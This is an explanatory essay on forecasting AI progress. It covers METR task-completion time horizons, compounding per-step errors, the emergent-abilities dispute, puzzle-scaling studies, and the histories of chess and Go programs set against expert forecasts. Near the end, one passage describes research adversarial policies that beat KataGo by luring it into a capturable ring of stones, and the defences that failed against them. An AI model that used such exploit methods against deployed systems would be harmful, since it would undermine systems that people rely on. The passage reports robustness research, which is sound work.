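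Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that METR's curve cannot always show whether failure rates stay constant or rise during a task. If the curve's 80 percent horizon is no more than a quarter of its 50 percent horizon, either a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates or a mixture with rising ones can reproduce it exactly. Better measurements of the same curve would not distinguish the two, but repeated attempts at the same task might.

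METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and failed every attempt at another third. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed or fail, six attempts at a task would all have had the same result only about 3 percent of the time. A 50 percent success rate at a given task length therefore mostly reflects which tasks contain something the agent can't do. The agent may handle nearly every step of such a task and still have no chance of finishing.

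Zhao's test compares the chance of succeeding in one attempt at a task with the chance of succeeding in both of two attempts. If every task has a constant failure rate, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. The curve for two successes should then match the single-success curve shifted by one doubling of task length. The shift would be larger if the failure rate fell during a task and smaller if it rose. In METR's older data, the shift was clearly smaller than one doubling for all five frontier systems when Zhao compared attempts from different batches. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

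This is evidence against Ord's revised view, though it depends on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, such as that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones. Zhao accepts that the result may only mean that the time a task takes humans is a rough measure of its difficulty. GPT-5 also solves some of METR's tasks every time and others never. Together, these results are stronger evidence that the gap comes from differences in difficulty between tasks than that it comes from agents becoming more reliable as they work.

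The shape of the curve matters a great deal for users who need high reliability. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, calculated from METR's curve that a system with a one-hour horizon at 50 percent success would have a horizon of less than a minute at 99 percent. Ord reports that the Weibull curve gives a 99 percent horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's curve does, although the two fit the data almost equally well. Nobody can yet say which is closer, because measuring the 99 percent horizon directly would require many more short tasks. Forecasts for work that needs 99 percent reliability are therefore much less certain than the ones usually quoted.

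### When steady progress looks like a threshold

The formula pⁿ can also make steady improvement look like a sudden breakthrough. In the table below, the error rate per step halves from each row to the next.

| Error rate per step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 43% | 0.02% |
| 4% | 66% | 2% |
| 2% | 82% | 13% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 61% |
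| 0.25% | 98% | 78% |

Success on the long task stays near zero for two generations and then climbs rapidly, even though the error rate per step shows the same improvement each generation. The system has not passed a threshold in the sense used here, because the trend seen on short tasks held throughout.

This was the main issue in a dispute about language models in 2022 and 2023. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. The paper called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. In arithmetic, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network.

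Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring had produced the jumps. An addition counts as correct only if every digit is right, so a smooth gain in accuracy per digit becomes a sharp gain in the score. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's arithmetic scores improved smoothly with model size. They also found that over 92 percent of the reported emergent abilities on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

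Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and objected that jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the model only picks a label. All-or-nothing scoring can also be appropriate, since an accountant can't use a sum with one wrong digit. I think the explanation is right for many of these curves, but it doesn't make the jumps easy to forecast. A forecaster would have needed to choose a suitable measure of partial success in advance and know roughly how many steps had to go right.

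The 2022 forum post *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* tested whether the tasks that improved most from one model size to the next also improved most at the following step. It used the scores of Google's PaLM model at three sizes, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Gains between the small and medium versions accounted for only 4 percent of the variation in gains between the medium and large ones. Results for DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla models were similar.

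Commenters objected that single tasks are noisy, that small models were often guessing, and that one set of three models is close to a single observation, however many tasks it covers. The author answered that pure noise would have produced a negative correlation, because a lucky score tends to be followed by a worse one. Another commenter suggested that noise and a real signal were roughly cancelling each other out.

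The table above suggests a further reason. On the 100-step task, successive halvings of the error rate add about 2, 12, 23, 24 and 17 percentage points to the success rate, so a small gain can be followed by a large one, or a large gain by a smaller one. Tasks at different points on such curves could easily show no correlation between one gain and the next, even if every underlying skill improved smoothly. The PaLM result is therefore good evidence against extrapolating a single task's score from its latest gain, but weak evidence that progress itself is erratic.

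### Making one puzzle longer

METR's long tasks differ from its short ones in many ways besides length. Puzzles don't have this problem because researchers can lengthen them without changing the rules.

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested language models on multiplication, among other problems. When asked for the answer directly, GPT-4 was correct 59 percent of the time on two three-digit numbers and 4 percent of the time on two four-digit numbers. The longer problem needs 16 single-digit products instead of 9. If the error rate per product had stayed the same, accuracy would have fallen only to about 39 percent, so accumulated errors don't explain the whole drop. Dziri and colleagues argued that the models were piecing together fragments of calculations from their training data without having learned the general procedure. As evidence, they reported that GPT-3, after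 training on many multiplications, was almost perfect on problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They used four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and collapsed to zero on large ones. Near the puzzle size at which accuracy collapsed, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more.

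Even a small, constant error rate can make accuracy collapse in the Tower of Hanoi, because a puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that made one error per thousand moves would solve 7 disks 88 percent of the time, 10 disks 36 percent of the time and 13 disks almost never. But length can't fully explain the failures, because one model made about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi yet went wrong after about four in a river-crossing puzzle with a much shorter solution.

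Lawsen (2025) criticized the experiment in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointing out that the largest Hanoi puzzles needed more text than the models could produce and that models were given a zero on river crossings that had no solution. When asked for a program that would print the moves, models could handle 15 disks. The unsolvable puzzles invalidate those river-crossing results, but output limits explain failures only on the largest towers, since 8 disks take just 255 moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated the tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* and found that models still struggled at around 8 disks, but easily solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers once the puzzles were solvable.

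Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested models on a task that required no planning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then had them look up words and keep a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when both were perfect on the first turn. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models that saw their own earlier mistakes made more of them. Making the models larger did not fix this, but letting them reason before each answer did. With reasoning, GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

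*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (September 2026) reports a larger experiment on newer systems, with 10,664 attempts. A constant failure rate per step best described the decline in accuracy in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, strong models stayed almost perfect up to some length and then failed abruptly. The kind of task mattered almost as much as the model, and accuracy fell fastest on ciphers. Ord's original model therefore does well when only the length of a task changes, but it can't predict the abrupt failures. These are the main danger for extrapolation, because they can't be foreseen from results on shorter versions of the task.

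### Noticing and repairing errors

All these calculations assume that one error ruins the result. Programmers make mistakes constantly and still finish, because they run the program, see it fail and fix it. If a system makes an error on a fraction e of its steps and repairs a fraction r of those errors, its rate of unrepaired errors is e(1 − r). With an error rate of 1 percent, repairing nine errors in ten raises success over 100 steps from 37 to 90 percent and makes the half-life ten times as long, the same gain as making a tenth as many errors and repairing none.

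Agents have become better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed attempts and found that newer models were much more likely to adapt after a mistake, while GPT-4 tended to repeat the action that had failed. The newer models still struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback. Agents have to notice an error before they can fix it, and this is easiest on verifiable tasks, so time horizons measured on such tasks may overstate what agents can do elsewhere.

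Another method is to do each step several times and take a vote. If three independent attempts each have a 1 percent error rate, the majority is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake rises from nearly zero to 74 percent. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used voting to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025). They used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, told it the strategy and had it choose one move at a time. Without voting, the model would have needed an error rate below one in 1.5 million to have even a 50 percent chance of finishing without a mistake.

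Voting worked because the researchers could divide the puzzle into tiny steps in advance and the model usually got each one right. On a step that a system always gets wrong, more attempts only add wrong votes. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that many long software tasks contain such a step, so completing them requires a system that can do it.

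## Chess: steady gains from deeper search

Extrapolating from easy tasks to hard ones eventually worked very well in chess, the example Bar-Hillel used to illustrate the first-step fallacy. The first program that could play a complete game, written in 1957, was about as good as a human beginner. Forty years later, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using the same basic method and far more computing power.

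### How a chess program searches

A chess program lists every legal move in the current position, then every reply to each move, and so on until it reaches a set depth. Programmers measure this depth in plies, where one ply is a move by one side. At the last ply, the program scores each position by adding up points for the pieces and for features such as control of the centre. It then passes the scores back to the first move, assuming that each side picks its best move.

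Suppose White can play A or B. After A, Black can choose between positions worth +3 and −1 to White. After B, Black can choose between +1 and 0. Black would pick −1 after A and 0 after B, so the program plays B, even though A could lead to the highest score.

The computation needed grows quickly as a program looks further ahead. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) explains that a typical position has about 38 legal moves, so each extra ply means scoring about 38 times as many positions. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning reduces that factor to about six. In the example, a program that has already scored B at 0 can drop A as soon as it finds the reply worth −1, without checking Black's other replies. Even with a factor of six, a search of 8 plies covers about 1.7 million positions and one of 12 plies about 2.2 billion.

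The program does not examine moves after the last ply. If it wins a knight on the eighth ply but would lose equal material on the ninth, an eight-ply search counts the knight as a gain. Most programs therefore follow sequences of captures a little further, until the position is quiet.

### What an extra ply is worth

In the late 1970s Ken Thompson, who helped build the chess machine Belle at Bell Laboratories, measured how much its play improved when it searched deeper. He played Belle against itself in 20-game matches, with one version searching one ply deeper than the other. The three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version, a gap of about 240 Elo points. The four-ply version scored 5.5 against the five-ply version, a gap of about 170.

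The second gap is smaller, but chance alone could easily move a 20-game score by two points. Thompson's next experiment matched every pair of depths from four to nine plies, again playing 20 games per pair. The gain from an extra ply began to shrink once Belle's rating passed about 2,000, the level of a strong club player.

*A New Self-Play Experiment* (Heinz, 2000) used far more data to show that, for one program, the benefit of searching one ply deeper than the opponent shrinks as both sides search deeper. Fritz 6 played 17,150 games against itself at depths from 5 to 12 plies, with at least 1,050 games in each match. As depth increased, the version with the extra ply won fewer games and drew more, while its share of losses stayed about the same. The decline was statistically significant at the 95 percent level. A later test of Houdini 3 covered a wider range. Doubling the number of positions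 it examined per move added 303 rating points at the lowest setting and only 79 at the highest.

Estimates of the value of faster hardware fell as programs improved. Around 1980, programmers expected each doubling of speed to add about 100 rating points. Robinson (1995) extrapolated from Ken Thompson's results to estimate a gain of about 40 points per doubling for machines rated above 2,500. *The New Chess World Champion* (2014) reports that the accepted figure dropped from 50 to about 30 between roughly 2004 and 2014.

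### Forecasts of a computer champion

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, made the best-known early forecast. In a November 1957 address, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), they predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In the passage quoted in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, they based this on recent programs and "the speed with which research in this field is progressing", but gave no figure for that speed.

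In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the research group AI Impacts rates the best program of 1957 at about 800, though on weak evidence. To produce a champion in the ten years Simon predicted, programs needed to gain roughly 2,000 points, or 200 a year. They gained fewer than 40 a year over the following decades. Asked about the prediction by email, Simon called the set of forecasts it belonged to "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again (Rapaport and Simon, 1998).

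John McCarthy, another founder of the field, made a more modest prediction in 1968. He had just lost a game at a party to David Levy, the Scottish champion, and told Levy that a program could beat him within ten years. Levy bet £500 against it, more than half his annual salary. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), Levy recalls that Seymour Papert later joined McCarthy's side and said he would have bet on five years.

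In August 1978, Levy won the deciding match against Chess 4.7, then the strongest program, by 3½ to 1½. He made quiet moves whose purpose was too many moves ahead for the program's search to find, and checked only that he wasn't walking into a short tactical trap. His one loss came when he abandoned this plan and played a sharp tactical game. Levy won a second bet in 1984, then lost 4–0 in 1989 to Deep Thought, a machine built by Hsu and colleagues. McCarthy's prediction had come true after 21 years instead of ten. When McCarthy paid the first bet in 1978, he wrote that he didn't mind losing, because he had expected an intelligent program to win and was sorry that all the real progress had come from brute-force search.

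Levy made his own forecast around 1986. He plotted the ratings that programs had achieved against people, fitted a straight line to them and extended it to the level of the world champion. He remembers the projected year as 1997, when Deep Blue won, and gives the same date in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*. But a contributor to the newsgroup thread *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps, 1993), summarising a book that Levy co-wrote in 1991, reported it as 1994. The thread predates the match, so it may be more reliable than Levy's memory. Even if the projected year was 1994, the forecast was still good, since it predicted eight years for something that took eleven.

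Extrapolating from the early milestones in Hsu and colleagues' history gives a similar answer. MacHack, the Greenblatt program that Bar-Hillel played, reached a rating of about 1,500, the standard of an average tournament player, in 1966. Belle passed 2,200 in 1983. A straight line through those two ratings rises 41 points a year and reaches 2,900, the figure Hsu and colleagues give for Kasparov's record, in 2000.

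Many specialists, including Levy, expected to wait longer than the line implied. In a survey of 43 experts and strong players at the 1989 computer championship, also reported in the thread, the average guess was 2005, excluding those who said never, and Levy's was 2014. Robert Hyatt, who co-wrote the former champion program Cray Blitz, had said 2000, but by 1993 he thought 2010 to 2020 more likely. His program could not judge whether an isolated passed pawn would win the game or be lost, and he doubted that general rules plus deeper search would be enough against Kasparov. Hyatt had correctly identified a weakness, but knowing about it did little to help him predict how long machines would need to overcome it or make up for it elsewhere.

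Hsu and colleagues, by contrast, were too optimistic. Deep Thought examined 750,000 positions per second and played at a level of about 2,600. They planned a successor more than a thousand times as fast. Each extra ply multiplies the number of positions by six, so a thousandfold speedup adds about 3.9 plies. They believed each ply was worth about 200 points, which implies a gain of about 770. This is consistent with their published forecast of a 3,400 rating, 500 points above Kasparov's record. They also forecast a victory, perhaps as soon as 1992.

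The hardware came late and was slower than planned. *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) reports that the machine that won in 1997 examined 200 million positions per second, about 267 times as many as Deep Thought. By the same arithmetic, this speedup should have added about 620 rating points and put Deep Blue 320 points above Kasparov, enough to score five points out of six. Deep Blue won by 3½ to 2½, which corresponds to a lead of about 60 points, and it had lost 4–2 the year before. This shortfall is consistent with diminishing returns, although twelve games are a small sample.

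| Forecast | Basis | Predicted date | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: computer champion | recent progress, unmeasured | by 1967 | 1997 |
| McCarthy, 1968: program beats Levy | confidence in AI research | by 1978 | 1989 |
| Levy, about 1986: program beats the champion | line through past ratings | 1997 or 1994 | 1997 |
| 43 specialists, 1989: same event | individual judgment | 2005 on average | 1997 |
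| Hsu and colleagues, 1990: same event | points per ply and planned hardware | perhaps 1992 | 1997 |

To predict from a trend when an event will happen, a forecaster needs to know how far the field has to go and how fast it is moving. Simon and Newell had a goal and some encouraging first results. By 1986 Levy had almost two decades of ratings that put programs and the world champion on the same scale. He also didn't need to forecast separately when faster machines would arrive, because past ratings already reflected the usual pace of new hardware and software. Hsu and colleagues understood the mechanism better than anyone, but their predicted date depended on finishing a particular machine.

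### Sixty years of ratings

Chess programs kept improving at a regular pace after they overtook people. In *Historic trends in chess AI*, AI Impacts examined the top program's rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. It found no single advance worth at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. The largest jump, in 2008, was worth four years. Part of it came from a strong new program, Rybka 3, and part from the association's move to faster computers at about the same time.

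*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with the computing power they used. Ratings rose by an average of 37.6 points a year, while computing power grew by 38 percent a year. Each tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 points, so linear progress in ratings required exponential growth in computing power. Differences in computing power accounted for 88 percent of the variation in ratings.

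That percentage probably overstates hardware's contribution. Software improved over the same years, and a simple regression can attribute the effect of one to the other when both improve together. Neil Thompson and colleagues themselves cite a test suggesting that a modern program could play at Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1994, with a tiny fraction of Deep Blue's computing power. Better software also helps explain how the long-run trend could stay straight even though any one program gained less and less from extra speed. A gain of 242 points per tenfold increase is 73 per doubling, well above the 30 to 50 that experts gave for top programs on faster hardware alone.

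Simon and Toshinori Munakata argued that knowledge also explained Deep Blue's improvement between its two matches with Kasparov. Its speed had only doubled, which they estimated added less than half a ply to its search depth, yet grandmasters saw a marked change in its play. They credited a larger store of opening moves, better scoring of positions and the ability to weigh features differently depending on the kind of position. IBM had said little about these changes, so the argument was partly guesswork, but it fits later evidence that software mattered a great deal.

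### Why the inference held

The inference held for the outcome. Deep Blue met the standard of beating the champion in a match, although Levy (1997) ranked it only among the world's top four players. AI Impacts estimates that programs passed the highest human rating in 2006. The inference also held for dates when the forecaster had a measured trend, but it failed badly for the forecaster who lacked one. The winning machine used the same basic method as earlier programs, with many refinements. It listed moves, scored positions and passed the scores back. Someone who had extrapolated from the brute-force programs of the 1970s would have been right about the outcome, the dates and the method. McCarthy, who expected programs to play more as people do, was wrong about the method.

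Extrapolation held up in chess partly because the task never changed. A program has the same board, rules and aim against Kasparov as against a beginner, and only needs to find better moves. Deeper search and better scoring were enough to produce strong long-term strategy, although Levy's win in 1978 had seemed to show that search could handle only short-term tactics. Nineteen years later, Deep Blue won the second game against Kasparov with slow positional play that Levy compared to that of "an absolute strategic genius".

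Programmers could also find out quickly whether a change had worked. A game ends within hours in a win, a loss or a draw, and a computer can play thousands against itself. Hsu and colleagues tuned many of the roughly 120 settings in Deep Thought's scoring automatically, by comparing its choices with the moves masters played in 900 games. Levy thought the annual computer tournaments mattered most, because rival programmers met there and traded ideas.

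Machines' ratings would not have risen in a straight line without rapid growth in computing power. Moravec (1998), in *Robot*, credited the rise to champion level to a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, careful scoring and especially a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore. Chip makers supplied much of that increase for reasons unrelated to chess. If computing power had grown by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage, each further 242 rating points would have taken about ten times as long as the previous 242, unless better software made up the difference.

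## Go: slow progress until the method changed

Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997. Late that year, the leading Go program, Handtalk, played three trainee professionals from Taiwan. It won two of the three games, but each opponent had given it a head start of 11 stones. More than 18 years passed before a Go program beat a top professional on even terms, and that program used a very different method from Deep Blue's.

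In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Amateur grades run from 30 kyu (a beginner) down to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan. In a handicap game, the weaker player places several stones before play starts, about one for each grade of difference. The website computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* rates the best professionals at 9 dan on the amateur scale and the program Handtalk in 1997 at about 6 kyu, 14 grades lower.

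### Why chess search did not carry over

A Go player has about 200 legal moves per turn, more than five times as many as a chess player, according to *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*. Even with alpha-beta pruning, an eight-ply search in Go would cover about 1.6 billion positions, nearly a thousand times as many as in chess.

Programs also had no good way to score an unfinished position. Adding up the pieces is a decent start in chess, but in Go, a player who has surrounded more territory may be weaker elsewhere as a result, and a stone placed early can decide a fight hundreds of moves later. The best scoring rules programmers could write were about as accurate as a beginner's judgment.

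Scoring positions was probably the bigger obstacle. People also play Go on a 9×9 board, where a player never has more than 81 moves to choose from, so searching ahead is not much harder than in chess. Yet until 2006, programs were weak kyu players on the small board too.

Searching deeper helps little if the program wrongly scores the positions it reaches. According to computer-go.info, processors kept doubling in power every two years from about 2000 to 2006, with little effect on Go programs. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* attributes this to the best algorithms scaling badly, if at all.

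### Monte Carlo tree search

The solution was to score finished games instead of unfinished positions. A finished game of Go is easy to score, so a program can play a position out to the end many times, choosing moves partly at random, and count how often each side wins. Both sides play equally poorly in these simulations, so if Black wins 60 of 100 games from one position and 45 from another, the first is probably better for Black.

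Monte Carlo tree search, which programmers developed in 2006, uses these simulated games to decide where to look next. The program repeats four steps until its time runs out:

1. It starts from the current position and follows moves through the tree of positions it has already stored, preferring moves that have won often or that it has rarely tried.
2. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it plays quick, partly random moves for both sides until the game ends.
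3. It adds the win or loss to the record of every stored position it passed through.
4. It adds the first new position from that game to the tree.

In the version by Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, the program picks the move with the highest value of

W/n + C·√(ln N / n)

where n is the number of times it has tried the move, W is how many of those games it won, N is the number of games from that position and C sets how much it explores. Suppose C is 1, move A has won 6 games out of 10 and move B has won 1 out of 2. A gets 1.10 and B gets 1.61, so the program tries B, about which it knows very little. If the records later stand at 70 out of 100 for A and 6 out of 20 for B, the values are 0.92 and 0.79, and it returns to A.

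This made faster processors useful again. Each extra simulated game makes the win rates a little more accurate and extends the tree along the most promising moves. Given enough games and a large enough C, the method is certain to find the best move, though that could take impossibly long. Many processors can also share the work. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, reports tests of two programs in which doubling the number of simulated games added around 100 Elo points, with smaller gains at higher levels.

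### From small boards to shrinking handicaps

The method worked first on small boards. Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone won the 9×9 gold medal at the 2006 Computer Olympiad, and MoGo, from a French team, became the first program to reach dan level on that board, as Gelly and Silver (2011) recount in *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go*. Full-board wins against professionals followed, with smaller and smaller handicaps. The British Go Association lists these among others:

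| Year | Program | Opponent | Handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | MoGo | 8-dan professional | 9 stones |
| 2008 | Crazy Stone | 4-dan professional | 8 stones |
| 2010 | MoGo and The Many Faces of Go | professionals | 7 stones |
| 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, 9-dan professional | 5 stones, then 4 |
| March 2013 | Crazy Stone | Yoshio Ishida, a former champion | 4 stones |
| June 2013 | Zen | another top professional | 3 stones |

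The handicap fell by six stones in five years. At that rate, the last three would have gone by the end of 2015.

These were exhibition games, though, and nobody knows how seriously the professionals took them. Tougher matches suggested that progress had stalled. In 2014 the German champion Franz-Jozef Dickhut, a 6-dan amateur, beat Crazy Stone in a best-of-five match without a handicap. In October 2015 he beat Zen three games to one.

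### What AlphaGo's networks added

That same month AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in a private match. It kept Monte Carlo tree search but added two kinds of neural network, one for each obstacle that had kept the chess method from working in Go.

A policy network assigns a probability to every legal move in a position, so the search can concentrate on a few good candidates out of 200. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) had already trained such a network on professional games. It predicted the expert's move in 55 percent of positions. Without any search, it played as well as a leading program that simulated two million positions per move.

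DeepMind also trained its policy network on expert games, then improved a copy by having it play earlier versions of itself. The improved copy produced the training data for the value network, which estimates who will win from an unfinished position. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) describes this data as 30 million positions, each with the result of playing on from there. It adds that the value network predicts who would win if the policy network played both sides, so its estimates are useful only if the policy is strong.

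During a game, the policy network trained on expert moves suggested which branches to explore, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains. For each new position, the program combined two estimates:

V = (1 − λ)·v + λ·z

Here v is the value network's estimate, z is the result of one quick simulated game, and λ is the weight given to the simulation, as set out in the survey *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021). Go programs now had a usable score for an unfinished position, as chess programs always had, but theirs came from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

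AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016, and a later version beat the top-ranked Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017. Grace (2020) notes in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that AlphaGo Zero then won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie. AlphaGo Zero learned entirely from games against itself.

### The forecasts

Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, said in 1997 that it might be "a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", or even longer. A computer beat Lee Sedol 19 years later. Hut then told the journalist George Johnson, in an article reprinted by the Deccan Herald, that he had been "way off". He had based his prediction on the claim that a bright beginner could beat every existing program within a few months of learning the game. That fairly described how weak the programs were, but not how fast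 they were improving.

From the late 1980s, the Ing Foundation of Taiwan offered prizes to programs that could beat trainee professionals at a series of handicaps. Grace finds that programs gained a little under one stone a year in these contests, though in jumps. At that rate, Handtalk would have taken somewhat more than 14 years to close its 14-grade deficit. A forecaster in 1997 would have had only a short record to use, and some stones may have been harder to gain than others, but even this crude estimate would have been far closer than Hut's.

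In the same year, David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, claimed that brute-force search was worthless for Go and that a program would have to play intelligently, as a person does. He was right about the kind of search that chess programs used. Monte Carlo tree search, which Fotland later adopted for his own program, is harder to classify as brute force or intelligent play, because it relies on enormous numbers of simulated games and very little knowledge of Go. AlphaGo's policy network is closer to what he had in mind, because it picks out good moves without searching.

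Coulom told Wired in 2014 that a program might beat a top professional without a handicap in "maybe ten years", adding that he didn't like making predictions. A program did it in two. Coulom knew Monte Carlo programs as well as anyone, and his estimate looks reasonable given how little they were improving, but neural networks were about to replace that method. In Go, as in chess, extrapolating from past results was more accurate than expert judgment. Hiroshi Yamashita, another Go programmer, had extended the trend in programs' strength in 2011 and arrived at 2015, only a year too early.

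### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

According to DeepMind, people had thought a win like AlphaGo's over Fan Hui was at least a decade away. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argued that AlphaGo contained little new AI technology and yet "broke trends on Go performance", in a passage quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*. He inferred that AI in general might make a similar leap without any warning in the performance of earlier systems.

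The opposing view is that AlphaGo did better because DeepMind gave it more people and hardware. Individuals, pairs and small university groups had written most earlier programs, whereas DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project. AlphaGo ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips against Fan Hui, while a computer Go event a year earlier had used two-core laptops. In DeepMind's tests, extra hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000. Rival programs were also improving quickly once they adopted neural networks. By January 2016, Facebook's Darkforest had a solid 5-dan rating on a popular Go server, and an experimental version of Zen had briefly reached 7 dan.

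But hardware can't be the whole explanation. A version of AlphaGo running on a single machine won 99.8 percent of its games against other programs, which corresponds to a lead of more than 1,000 Elo points. Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 246 Elo points in Go. At that rate, AlphaGo would have needed more than 20,000 times its rivals' computing power to get its lead from hardware alone. Some of those rivals were weak, so its lead over the best of them was probably smaller, but the networks clearly added a great deal.

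How far ahead of the trend AlphaGo was depends on which trend one extends. Zen lost to a 6-dan amateur five months before AlphaGo beat a 9-dan professional. That jump of at least three grades would have taken about three years at the long-run rate of one stone a year. If one instead extends the trend of shrinking handicaps from 2008 to 2013, AlphaGo was almost exactly on time. People had expected the result ten years later, a larger gap than either trend supports. DeepMind's staff and hardware help explain the jump in hindsight, but a forecaster in 2014 could have used them only by guessing that a company like Google would work on the problem.

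### Strength in unusual positions

Go programs soon became much stronger than people, and from 2019 players could download KataGo, one of the strongest. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. The first version got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This worked only when KataGo used little or no search, and a simple rule about when to pass prevented it.

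The second version was much harder to stop. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The attack won 97 percent of games when KataGo ran 4,096 rounds of search per move, enough to make KataGo stronger than any person. At ten million rounds, which can take over an hour per move, the attack still won 72 percent.

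Yet human amateurs easily beat the attacking program. No single Elo rating can represent both results, because a 97 percent score against KataGo implies a rating about 600 points above KataGo's, while losses to amateurs imply a rating far below it. Elo ratings predict results only among opponents who play in roughly the usual way.

People can also use the trick. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine stones, the same handicap that MoGo had needed against a professional in 2008. Older programs had a similar weakness. According to the British Go Association, strong players in 1998 who knew how to exploit a program could beat it after giving it 25 to 30 stones.

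KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attack then almost never worked, but after further training the attacking program won 47 percent of games at 4,096 rounds. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions and tried two others:

| Defence | Best result for a newly trained attacker at 65,536 rounds per move |
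|---|---|
| More training on positions with rings | won 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternately training attacker and defender | won 42% |
| A different type of neural network (a vision transformer) | won 78% |

The defences made attacks require more compute, and Tseng and colleagues found that protecting a program against any one fixed attack took little compute. But the protection did not carry over to slightly different rings, which a human novice would handle as easily as the first kind. As of their January 2025 revision, no defence had held against a newly trained attacker. They suspect self-play is the cause, since a program that only plays against itself may never encounter the positions that would expose its mistake.

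KataGo's flaw doesn't change the verdict on the old forecasts, which were about beating champions, but it does limit what "superhuman" means. KataGo's results against strong players didn't reveal that it would fail at something beginners can learn, and for about three years the professionals and enthusiasts who used it seem not to have exploited the flaw. It hardly mattered in ordinary games, but a similar flaw would matter much more in work where someone is looking for weaknesses, or where a single bad failure outweighs many good results.

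### A threshold for one method

Faster processors had taken chess programs from beginner to champion, but they could not do the same for Go programs that used the same kind of search, because those programs could not tell a good position from a bad one. Monte Carlo tree search overcame this limit on the processors of the day. No one knows whether it could have reached professional level without neural networks, because programmers changed methods first. Crazy Stone and Zen, which used it, seemed to be stuck at strong amateur level, and each doubling of computing power was adding less.

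Thompson and colleagues found that computing power accounted for 49 percent of the variation in Go programs' strength since 1990, compared with 88 percent in chess, roughly as one would expect if progress in Go also depended on new methods. Hut and Fotland were right that the programs of 1997 were taking the wrong approach, but Hut mistakenly used the limits of those programs to predict when any program would win. Programs gained about one stone a year, and by 2013 that rate had continued through one change of method. It was a better guide to when machines would win than the limits of any single method.

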